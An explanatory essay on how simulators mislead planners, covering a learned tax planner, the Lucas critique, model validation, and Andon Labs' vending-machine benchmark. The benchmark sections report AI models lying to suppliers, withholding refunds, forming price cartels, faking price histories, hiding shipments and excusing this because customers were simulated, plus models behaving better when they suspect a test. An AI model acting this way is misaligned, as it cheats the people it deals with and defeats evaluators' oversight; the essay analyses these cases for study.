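The 2022 comparison used the elasticity that worked best for Saez's formula, whereas the 2020 comparison used one estimated from the workers' incomes. This may explain part of the drop from 16 to 12 per cent. With ten workers, a version of the US federal tax schedule often did better than Saez's formula on equality times productivity, so the learned planner's lead over the best alternative may be smaller than 8.6 per cent.

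The formula lost because it leaves out how one worker's response to tax affects the others. In the simulation, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins made the best builder buy less wood and stone, which lowered the income of the two least skilled workers, although neither earned enough to pay that rate. The formula gave the best results with an elasticity of about 3, while the usual estimate was 0.87. When Zheng and colleagues tested a simpler economy without such interactions, the learned planner and the formula produced nearly the same rates.

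### Tax avoidance that the planner could answer

The highest earners learned to alternate between years of high and low income. This lowers their total tax when the rate falls as income rises. For example, if the tax is 50 per cent on the first 160 coins earned each year and 20 per cent on anything above, a worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 160 in total. A worker who earns nothing in the first year and 320 coins in the second pays 112.

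The workers did this under Saez's formula and the learned planner, which both lowered rates over part of the income range, but not under the federal schedule, whose rates only rise with income. The planner could have removed the incentive by setting rates that only rise, but its training favoured keeping a schedule that the workers could game. It lost more revenue when the workers gamed the schedule more, yet it still collected the most revenue of all the systems tested. Because the avoidance happened inside the simulation, the planner's score already included the resulting losses.

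### Responses that the workers did not have

Zheng and colleagues distinguish this gaming from tax evasion, which was impossible because the workers could not hide income. The workers also could not emigrate, since the economy was closed. They could not earn a return on their coins or buy better tools with them, so a tax on high incomes could not reduce later production by discouraging investment. Collecting the tax cost nothing. The planner could change all seven rates every year without a vote, and workers could not campaign against the changes.

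Any of these omissions could change which schedule is best. Take emigration, with invented numbers. Three workers earn 60 coins each and a skilled builder earns 420. The planner can tax the builder 80 or 160 coins and share the money equally among all four. Assume that everyone works just as hard in either case, but that the real builder would leave if the tax exceeded 100. Equality times productivity is then:

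| Tax on the builder | If nobody can leave | If the builder can leave |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 320 | 320 |
| 160 | 400 | 180 |

A planner trained in the closed economy chooses the higher tax. Under that tax in the open economy, the three remaining workers are equal but much poorer. How many high earners would leave is an empirical question, but the simulator assumes that none would. A planner can come to depend on this assumption even if nothing in the planner refers to emigration.

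That exploit would be self-defeating, because the government would soon notice the lost revenue. Other omissions could shift harm onto other people. Everyone in the simulation can work, so a tax schedule would not be penalized for leaving real people who cannot work worse off. The simulator does represent workers' fatigue, but the planner's goal, equality times productivity, counts only coins. If the planner ignores fatigue, the cause is the choice of goal rather than an omission from the simulator.

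Leaving out human behaviour can also make a tax look more necessary than it is. The simulated workers in Zheng and colleagues' model care only about their own coins and labour. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of learned policies, points out that real communities often develop their own norms against overusing shared land or water, and that people in economic games will pay to punish those who don't cooperate. A planner trained on selfish agents might recommend a tax for a problem the community already controls.

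### Trials with human players

The 2020 paper also reports a partial test of transfer to human players. Zheng and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups of four played five-minute rounds under four systems in random order: no tax, the federal schedule, Saez's rates and a schedule learned by the AI. Players received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their coins and labour in the game, for a total of about $20 an hour.

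The researchers removed trading from the game because they could not make a usable interface for it, and they counted only building as labour. Human players produced less than the AI workers, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three.

The first batch had 58 players and 51 usable rounds. Measured by equality times productivity, the AI's schedule did significantly better than having no tax and about as well as the federal and Saez schedules. In the second batch, with 60 usable rounds, it beat all three alternatives on a measure of wellbeing that gives more weight to poorer players.

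The researchers did not test human players with the planner that had achieved the 16 per cent gain, so these results don't show that the gain failed to transfer. That planner adjusted its rates from year to year, whereas the human players faced a fixed schedule. Among AI workers, too, this schedule had only been competitive with Saez's rates. The researchers had chosen it from several successful candidates after finding that planners with more random behaviour transferred badly.

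The analysis excluded 14 of the 125 rounds because total production was below 1,000 coins, a sign that players had lost their connection or stopped moving. But production is half of the score, so this rule could have removed evidence of a tax that discouraged people so much that they gave up.

In the trials, people blocked each other's access to wood and stone and sometimes trapped each other in corners, which the AI workers had not learned to do. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of trading, since a worker who can buy from others has less reason to block them. But the players could not emigrate, hide income or vote. Like the experts in the crisis games, they brought human judgement to a model with the same omissions, so the trials mainly tested whether the tax schedule depended on workers behaving like trained AI agents.

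### The Lucas critique

Economists worried about simulated policies long before they used AI. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised fitting equations to past behaviour and then using them to compare new policies. People's past behaviour was a response to the policies they expected at the time, so when the policy changes, their behaviour changes too, and the fitted equations no longer apply.

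One of his examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect on investment by assuming that companies would treat any credit as permanent. But governments often use such credits to fight recessions, and a company that expects the credit to end soon has a reason to buy now. Let $q$ be the chance that a credit now switched off will be on next year, and $p$ the chance that a credit now switched on will stay on. In Lucas's simple model, the true effect of switching it on, divided by the effect estimated for a permanent credit, is

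$$\frac{1 + r + (q-p)(1-\delta)}{r + \delta},$$

where $r$ is the company's cost of capital and $\delta$ the rate at which equipment wears out. A permanent credit has $q = 0$ and $p = 1$, which gives a ratio of 1. With $r = 0.14$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one gives a ratio of about 4.5. The standard method would therefore be wrong by a factor of more than four, even if it fitted the past perfectly.

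Zheng and colleagues write that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its workers relearn their behaviour as the taxes change. This is an improvement over fixed equations, and the income shifting shows that the workers do adapt. But they can relearn only within the actions, preferences and skills that the designers gave them, so the critique still applies to everything that the designers fixed. For instance, a lasting tax on skilled work might discourage people from training for it, but in the simulation skill never changes during a run.

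Lucas also argued that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a policy only when both groups share a view of what the policy is. He therefore thought that economists could assess stable, well-understood rules much better than improvised ones. The AI Economist's simulated workers had hundreds of millions of steps to learn how the planner behaves. Real taxpayers would have no such practice, and Zheng and colleagues say they cannot intuitively explain the tax schedules learned in their more complex economies. Taxpayers might respond to such a schedule quite differently from simulated workers who had effectively memorised it.

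### Why matching past data is not enough

Builders of economic agent-based models check them against reality. *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual procedure. The modeller chooses known patterns, such as the distribution of company sizes or the way investment moves with the business cycle, then builds a model and tests whether it reproduces them. The modeller often sets the parameters by searching for values that bring simulated statistics, such as averages and variances, as close as possible to the real ones. The modeller tests the effect of changing a tax rate or a regulation only after these steps.

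Fagiolo and colleagues rank models from 0 to 3. A level 0 model is a caricature. A level 1 model matches large-scale patterns qualitatively, a level 2 model matches them numerically, and a level 3 model also matches the behaviour of individual people or companies. Economics journals expect at least level 1. The AI Economist arguably reaches that level, because its designers set skills and labour costs so that incomes would roughly follow the American distribution, and its workers specialise as real ones do. But Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it is not grounded in real-world data.

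Different models can reproduce the same facts for different reasons. In one test that Fagiolo and colleagues describe, researchers generated data from each of nine simple statistical models, then tried to identify which model had produced it. Choosing the model with the closest average was right only 44 per cent of the time. A newer method that compares patterns of rises and falls was right 88 per cent of the time. In *A Method for Agent-Based Models Validation*, Guerini and Moneta estimate which variables influence which others in the model and in real data, then compare the results. This is more relevant to policy because a government needs to know what its intervention will cause.

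A model that passes such a test has passed it only for the policies in the data. Suppose a country's top tax rate has always been between 30 and 45 per cent. One model assumes that high earners never leave, and another assumes that they leave in large numbers above 60 per cent. The two models fit the country's history equally well. A planner that uses the first model may recommend a rate of 70 per cent, and the past data cannot show whether high earners would leave at that rate. In an earlier survey, Fagiolo, Windrum and Moneta listed such counterfactuals among the core problems of validation, along with models that have too many adjustable parameters.

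A planner that searches thousands of schedules is also more likely to choose such an untested rate than an analyst who compares two moderate reforms. An uncertainty penalty would help only if the planner used both models, since they disagree about the 70 per cent rate.

A more demanding check is to fit the model only to data from before a major tax reform and then see whether it predicts how people responded. This tests the model on a change of policy, although success on one reform is weak evidence that it would predict responses to a much larger or different one. *The AI Economist* and its 2021 follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, warn against using their learned policies in the real world.

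### Language models as simulated taxpayers

Newer simulations replace the trained workers with language models that play people. In *LLM Economist* (2025), each simulated taxpayer has a written persona based on US census survey data, and another language model sets the taxes. The paper presents such models as test beds for policy "long before real-world deployment". *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language model planner achieved a better social outcome than Saez's formula and two other tax systems. Like the AI Economist's result, this one comes from the planner's own simulation, so whether it would hold in a real economy depends on how closely the simulated taxpayers behave like real ones.

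Language models are trained on text about emigration, tax havens and protest, so they might suggest responses to a tax that the designer forgot. But the simulated people can act on these suggestions only if the simulator allows it. *LLM Economist* keeps skills fixed, lets people adjust their labor instantly, and leaves trade for future work, although workers in the AI Economist could already trade.

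The personas are also less realistic than their census origins suggest. The program draws each characteristic from its own distribution and only approximates the correlations between them. Suppose 30 per cent of people have a degree, 10 per cent have a high income, and 8 per cent have both. Independent draws would give both to only 3 per cent of personas. The simulated population would match the census on each characteristic but misrepresent who pays a tax on high incomes. All the taxpayers also run on the same small model, with 8 billion parameters, so they may behave in similar ways even when their personas differ greatly.

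The best-known evidence that language models can imitate particular people comes from a 2024 study in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. Models given the interviews predicted the participants' answers to a large social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But a two-hour interview holds far more information than a short persona based on census data, and answering a survey differs from deciding how much to work, or whether to move, after a tax rise.

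The Lucas critique applies here too, because the models were trained on text that people wrote under existing tax systems. One could ask simulated taxpayers how they would change their working hours and reported income under a reform that took place after the training data ends, then compare the answers with tax records. An older reform would be a weaker test, since a model might reproduce what economists later wrote about it.

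## Language models running simulated shops

Byrd's trader had no information about whether spoofing is legal, but a language model running a simulated shop has been trained on text about price-fixing and consumer rights. It can also often detect that the shop isn't real. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, spent much of 2026 recording how leading models run such shops. Many lied to suppliers, refused refunds or fixed prices with rivals, and some justified this by writing that it was only a simulation.

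### A year with a vending machine

The first version of the benchmark mostly tested whether a model could keep a business going at all. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed. A model would misread a delivery schedule, forget an order or get stuck in a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered.

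*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, gives a model $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year. The model searches for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or change the terms after a deal. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for their money back. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

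The score is the bank balance at the end. Andon Labs tells the model in the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before it starts, that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and agree on prices, but each has its own score.

### What the simulated year leaves out

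Sales in the simulation depend on factors such as the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price. Andon Labs does not list the shop's past treatment of customers as a factor, so refusing a refund seems not to reduce later sales, though it might in a real shop. If a regular customer buys one snack a week at a profit of $1.25, that customer is worth $65 a year, so refusing a $3.50 refund pays only if the chance of driving the customer away is below about 5 per cent. The simulated year also ends on a known date, after which goodwill is worth nothing.

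Enforcement is weak too. Agents in the Arena can use a tool to report another agent's unfair behaviour, and they can email management. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says that every email to management received the same automatic reply and nobody ever intervened. Andon Labs describes no competition authority or consumer court, and the customers and suppliers are not people who can lose money.

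The unpaid refunds are partly the result of a badly chosen goal. The simulator represents a customer who wants $3.50 back, but the score ignores whether the customer gets it. Even a perfect simulator would reward a refusal if the customer was never coming back. A price cartel depends more on what the simulator leaves out, because real cartel members risk fines and betrayal to the authorities. But real cartels can last for years and make a lot of money at their customers' expense, so this too is a cost-shifting exploit.

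### Refunds, false quotes and cartels

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged $8,018, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. Inc. magazine quotes Andon Labs as finding that the model was highly motivated to win and "took concerning actions more often than prior models". TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar. The model agreed to a refund, then decided not to pay it because "every dollar matters". According to Claude World, an unofficial site that quotes Andon Labs' findings, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes in its review of the year. The model also obtained a 40 per cent discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from nobody else. In the Arena, it recruited all three competitors into a cartel.

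Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, three months later, showed no deception of this kind and joined fewer cartels. When the model joined one, it first considered whether another agent might report it. It noted that price coordination by message was "allowed in this sim", agreed to the deal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

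The deception returned in June with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the model invented a lower quote from a competing distributor and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, but GPT-5.5 never did.

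Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations of its own. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to price-fixing. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude. That doesn't fully explain the gap, because the share of its emails that proposed coordination was also more than twice as high.

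Opus 5 set a record in the summer, averaging $11,182 when running its machine alone. In the Arena, it proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games and then broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. Breaking a price truce is unusual misconduct because it benefits customers. Opus 5 had recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but TechRepublic reports that it later proposed setting price floors and dividing products between the competitors.

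Three newer models no longer formed cartels, but all three still lied to suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had clearly made the number up on purpose, because models often misremember prices. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda, and the supplier matched that price. It was actually paying $1.35, having asked its current supplier for $1.00 and not received it. It also multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as months of price history. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

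Yet Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

### Whether the misconduct paid

EURISKO could hardly have won its tournaments with a conventional fleet. Misconduct is much less important to success in Vending-Bench. These are average balances for models running a machine alone, with what Andon Labs found about their dealings with suppliers:

| Model | Average balance | Lies to suppliers |
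|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | None found |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None found |

The models that lied averaged $10,680 and the others $10,886. The models differ in many other ways, and a false quote sometimes did win a discount, so these averages don't measure how much lying helps. The results do show that a model can reach the top of this group without lying. Only Gemini 4 Carbon has since done better than GPT-6 Astra, with $16,484.

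Refunds mattered even less. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The difference is about $108 a game, or 1 per cent of Opus 5's average when playing alone. Ordinary business skill offers far more, since Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

The scores also can't show that refusing to collude reduced Opus 5.5's earnings. When each model ran a machine alone, Opus 5.5 earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5, but neither had rivals to collude with. Andon Labs also gives a margin of about $2,100 for Opus 5's average, so the difference may be partly luck.

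### Simulation awareness

*Simulation awareness* is a language model's stated or inferred belief that its situation is simulated. A model can use this belief as an excuse, because a simulated customer cannot lose real money. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs thinks Opus 4.8 could rationalise its cartels in the same way.

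The excuse that there are no victims doesn't fit everything Fable 5 wrote. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, "even in a simulation". Later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement with a competitor and wrote that this could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". A model that relied on the absence of victims would not need a cover story unless it expected somebody to read its emails and judge them.

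That expectation is another effect of simulation awareness, and it can make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 rejected one agreement because it was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs concluded that this model seemed to decline unethical actions mainly because it feared the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons. A model that believes it is in a simulation may therefore cheat because it thinks nobody will be harmed, or follow the rules because it thinks it is being watched, and it may do both within a single year.

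Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, became suspicious of nearly everything in Andon Labs' benchmark, according to a summary of the lab's findings by the Chinese outlet 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model remembered the paper about the benchmark, including that every product has a price elasticity (how much sales fall as its price rises), a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, took a customer's complaint for a test question and doubted that its trading partners were real. It was often right, because Andon Labs' public description of the benchmark mentions failing suppliers and refund demands. But it placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and paid 40 per cent more for the same goods. It finished twelfth, with $9,628, which Andon Labs blames only partly on caution, since the model was also weak at bargaining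 and remembering things.

A small experiment with programming tasks shows that a model can behave very differently when it believes it is being tested. In a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when peralice told the model in one added line that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

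This makes good conduct in Vending-Bench harder to interpret than bad conduct. When Opus 5.5 rejected collusion thirty times, it may have objected to cartels, or it may have become better at noticing that Andon Labs was watching. Anthropic's audits give a rough check on the second explanation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), another LessWrong post, collects the share of audit transcripts in which a model's internal activity linked a belief that it was being tested to a real choice. The share was 32 per cent for Opus 5, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. The rise from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is small, so it probably doesn't explain a change from cartels in every game to none. As cheema complains, though, Anthropic says little about whether the belief made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

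Andon Labs could separate the two effects by running the same shop with different opening statements. One group of models would get no added statement, a second would be told that all the customers are simulated, a third that Andon Labs will assess their honesty, and a fourth that real people have ordered the goods and will pay for them. If misconduct dropped mostly in the third group, fear of assessment would be the more likely reason for restraint. If it dropped mostly in the fourth, the models' misconduct would have depended on there being no real victims. The fourth statement works only if the model believes it, and a model that has read the benchmark's paper may not.

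### Instructions and training

The models' instructions also push them towards misconduct. Andon Labs has told them to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an Arena prompt that went further by threatening to shut down the agents that made less money.

But models given the same task behaved very differently: GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned more than any Claude model. The demand for profit therefore isn't enough to cause the misconduct, although it may be necessary. The obvious test is to add a sentence telling the model to deal honestly and obey competition law. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced improper trades in Nandi and colleagues' simulated market. TechRepublic also cites a benchmark of AI managers in which explicitly telling models not to coerce others reduced the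 worst behaviour in every model tested.

Some models may also follow bad instructions too readily. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often complied with system-prompt instructions to state things it knew to be false. Telling a model to maximise profit isn't telling it to lie, so this is only indirect evidence about how models behave in the simulated shops.

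Andon Labs blames much of the misbehavior on training. It thinks that models come to want to misbehave if training rewards it, but look for justifications because they don't want to think of themselves as bad. The differences between versions fit this explanation. Among Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 talked about integrity, Opus 4.6 formed cartels, Opus 4.8 behaved better, Fable 5 and Opus 5 behaved worse, and Opus 5.5 didn't collude. OpenAI's models got worse, with GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra quoting real prices and GPT-6 Sol not doing so. The task stayed much the same, so the cause is probably in the models. It could be training that rewarded winning by any means, weaker training in honesty, or more skill at negotiation and more interest in the other agents. Outsiders can't tell which from the scores and emails.

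Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what is most harmful. Another possible explanation is that its training contained many clear examples of fraud and few of shopkeepers fixing prices. One way to test these explanations would be to offer the model a chance to commit undetectable fraud and a chance to join a price-fixing scheme that was certain to be detected.

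### Is it only a game?

This behaviour can reasonably be defended, since nobody lost any money. People bluff at poker and betray their allies in the board game Diplomacy, and their friends don't conclude that they are dishonest. Lenat exploited the Traveller rules and won fairly. Vending-Bench's suppliers try to swindle the model, and the model has instructions to do whatever it takes. If it has identified the customers as simulated, it harms no one by keeping their $3.50, and an evaluator who calls this misconduct mistakes skilled play for bad character.

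The defence works only if the model is right that it is in a game. Andon Labs also runs real vending machines, where an agent orders stock, sets prices and answers customers' messages, so real and simulated shops can look much alike to the agent. Real suppliers go bankrupt too, and Fable 5.2 might suspect that a real bankruptcy was staged. Suppose that models run 100 real shops and mistake one in twenty for a simulation. In those five shops, the model would see no reason to pay refunds to real customers.

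Cheating real customers by mistake also does more harm than paying simulated ones by mistake, because it takes people's money, while the other error loses the model about 1 per cent of its score on the figures above. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in a passage that cheema quotes, therefore recommends that the model "behave as if the consequences may be real", even when it suspects a test.

The comparison with poker is also weak because poker players have all agreed that bluffing is part of the game. Andon Labs built Vending-Bench because it expects models to manage entire businesses soon, so the simulation is meant to represent a world where customers have a right to refunds and cartels are illegal, even though no rule enforces this. A demanding employer might also tell a manager to do whatever it takes, but that would not make a cartel legal. The model could still be blameless if it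 honestly took the instruction as permission to play a game. But then Andon Labs would learn little from its results about how the model would run a business, which is the purpose of the test.

### Real shops

The first real shops had nearly the opposite problem. In Project Vend in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic describes the experiment as the logical next step after the simulation, and told the agent, known as Claudius, that it could sell more than ordinary snacks. Staff talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items. The simulation had left out customers who would try this. Claudius also sold metal cubes below cost, and the shop lost money. A later machine at the Wall Street Journal, which Futurism compares with Opus 4.6's ruthless performance, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

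Claudius's kindness to real people and Opus 4.6's ruthlessness to simulated ones could be due to the models' ages rather than to whether the people were real. Claudius ran on a model from early 2025, a year before Opus 4.6, and models of that generation were not known for forming cartels in simulation either. Their failures in the first Vending-Bench were forgotten orders and meltdowns. To separate the effect of reality from that of the model's age, Andon Labs would have to run one model with the same instructions in a real shop and a simulated one at about the same time. The real shop would need close supervision if the model was one that lies to suppliers.

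Real deployments restore some of what the simulation lacks. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales. Customers can complain on Slack, the office messaging service, where their colleagues may see the complaint, and Andon Labs restocks the machines for a fee, so people are well placed to notice an unpaid refund. A lie in a private email to a wholesaler would be harder to notice, and the wholesaler might never find out.

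Andon Labs has since given agents more independence. An agent named Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, and accepted a loss on one event in return for exposure. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent their own businesses and compete for real profit. By December 2026, fifteen of these businesses, selling things like funeral programmes and translations, had made 12 sales in total. Each had lost between $18 and $503, for a combined loss of $2,742.

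These businesses are too new and too different from a vending machine for a proper measurement of the reality gap. They do show that Vending-Bench omits a problem unrelated to ethics, which is that a new business has to find its customers. In the simulation, customers come to the machine on their own, and a formula determines how many.

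## How a planner can check a plan against what its model omits

An AI that used Vending-Bench to plan a real business would probably overestimate its sales, but it could notice this before spending any money by asking where the simulated customers came from. A fuller check of a plan made in a simulator has six steps:

1. Find out which features of the simulator produce the plan's advantage.
2. List the costs, benefits and people that the simulator leaves out.
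3. Put each missing item back over a plausible range and see whether the plan still wins.
4. Test the plan in a simulator that other people built independently.
5. Run a small, reversible trial that measures the missing quantity.
6. Tell whoever must decide what the plan depends on.

Engineers, military modellers and public planners already use most of these steps.

### What the simulator is approved for

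A planner can begin with the simulator's documentation, if it exists. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) requires three kinds of assessment for the models it uses to support decisions. *Verification* is checking whether the program matches its developers' specification. *Validation* is assessing how accurately the model represents the real world for a particular purpose, and *accreditation* is official approval to use it for that purpose only. The record must state the intended use and the model's assumptions and limitations.

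DoD's manual for weapons testing, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), allows testers to approve a model only for the range of conditions in which they have validated it. It also calls for checks that linked programs don't rest on conflicting assumptions, which was a danger at Millennium Challenge. Under a similar NASA standard (2024), engineers compare each proposed use of a model with the uses its developers considered permissible.

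Suppose a company validated a warehouse simulator for choosing shelf layouts, using records from eight-hour shifts, and an AI planner now uses it to choose shift lengths. The simulator has no bugs and predicts the effects of moving shelves well, but nobody has compared its predictions with a real 12-hour shift. A high score for a 12-hour shift is therefore weak evidence that it would work well. The planner can recognize this before simulating any schedules if someone wrote down the simulator's intended use.

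### Tracing the gain in a warehouse

The numbers in the rest of this example are invented. The warehouse runs day and night, with 30 people picking orders at any time. The simulator deducts half an hour of each person's work at the start of every shift for handing over and settling in, but it does not model fatigue. With three eight-hour shifts, changeovers take 45 of the day's 720 hours of work. With two 12-hour shifts they take 30, which leaves 15 more hours for picking. If an hour of picking is worth €40 and the warehouse opens 350 days a year, the longer shifts bring in an extra €210,000 a year. Each person works the same weekly hours on either schedule.

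To find the source of the gain, the planner switches off one feature of the simulator at a time. When it sets the changeover time to zero, the two schedules score the same, so the whole gain comes from fewer changeovers. Real changeovers take time too, so this saving is real, but the schedule may still have drawbacks that the simulator omits.

If the planner extends the plan to a single 24-hour shift, it scores even higher, with 705 hours of picking a day against 690 for the 12-hour shifts. That result isn't believable, so the simulator must lack whatever limits the length of a real shift. Exaggerating a plan until it becomes absurd is an easy way to find a factor the simulator omits, although it won't reveal one that matters only at moderate values.

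Baines, Mason and colleagues write in *Humans* that factory simulators treat people much like equipment and frequently overestimate a factory's capacity. They added two human effects, one at a time, to a model of an engine assembly line. Ageing cut output to 78 per cent of its maximum when every worker was 65, while the daily rhythm of alertness cut it by only about 1 per cent. They had not validated either effect on real assembly workers, but the difference shows why a planner has to estimate the size of an omitted effect before deciding that it matters.

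### Putting the missing costs back

The list of missing items has to come from sources outside the simulator, such as accident records, employment law and the people who do the work. It should include benefits, because a planner that adds back only drawbacks will be biased against anything new. The obvious drawbacks of long shifts are slower work, mistakes and injuries, but *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of shift patterns, also reports that 12-hour shifts give workers more days off and, in some studies, greater job satisfaction.

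Leaving a cost out of a model amounts to assuming it is zero. *Robust decision making*, a method developed at the research organisation RAND, replaces such assumptions with ranges. Analysts run a model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions that separate a plan's successes from its failures.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a policy analysis whose conclusion depended on setting one quantity to zero. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND's analysts varied this compensation from 0 to 100 per cent of the losses, along with 16 other uncertain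 quantities. They found that renewing the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero, because fewer uninsured owners would need compensating, and Congress did renew it.

The warehouse planner can treat fatigue in the same way. Let $s$ be the fraction by which people slow down in the last four hours of a 12-hour shift. Those hours account for 240 hours of picking a day, worth €3.36 million a year. Let $R$ be the risk of injury on long shifts divided by the risk on short ones, and suppose that the eight-hour schedule leads to ten injuries a year, each costing the company €50,000. The company's yearly advantage from long shifts is then

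$$A = 210{,}000 - 3{,}360{,}000\,s - 500{,}000\,(R-1).$$

The break-even point is where $A = 0$. If long shifts cause no extra injuries, the eight-hour schedule is better once people slow down by more than 6.25 per cent. If they don't slow down at all, it is better once $R$ exceeds 1.42.

Some evidence about $R$ comes from *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours* (Matre, Skogstad and colleagues, 2021), which combined studies comparing working days of about 12 hours or more with days of eight hours or less. The three better studies gave a ratio of 1.24 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.40). All eight together gave the same ratio, but with a wider interval of 0.85 to 1.81. Matre and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low. An older review, summarised in *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession*, put the accident risk at 12 hours at double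 the risk at eight.

Injuries also cost the people who suffer them. Suppose each one costs the worker another €50,000 in lost earnings and pain. With no slowdown, the yearly advantage of long shifts is:

| Injury ratio $R$ | Counting only the company's costs | Counting the workers' losses too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | €285,000 | €360,000 |
| 1.11 | €155,000 | €100,000 |
| 1.24 | €90,000 | −€30,000 |
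| 1.40 | €10,000 | −€190,000 |
| 1.81 | −€195,000 | −€600,000 |
| 2.00 | −€290,000 | −€790,000 |

Counting the workers' losses lowers the break-even ratio from 1.42 to 1.21, just below the best estimate of 1.24. So at that estimate, the choice of schedule depends on whose losses the planner counts. The workers' benefits should be counted too. If the extra days off were worth €100,000 a year to them, the break-even ratio would rise to 1.31, and the long shifts would again be the better choice at the best estimate.

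### Legal duties and other people's rights

A break-even calculation assumes that the company may accept any cost if the gain is large enough. That is reasonable for electricity, but not for a legal duty. The European Union's *Directive 2003/88/EC* (2003) on working time requires member states to guarantee workers at least 11 consecutive hours of rest a day and an average week of no more than 48 hours. Night workers whose jobs involve special hazards or heavy physical strain may not work more than eight hours in any 24-hour period that includes night work. The directive's preamble says that workers' safety should not be subordinated to "purely economic considerations".

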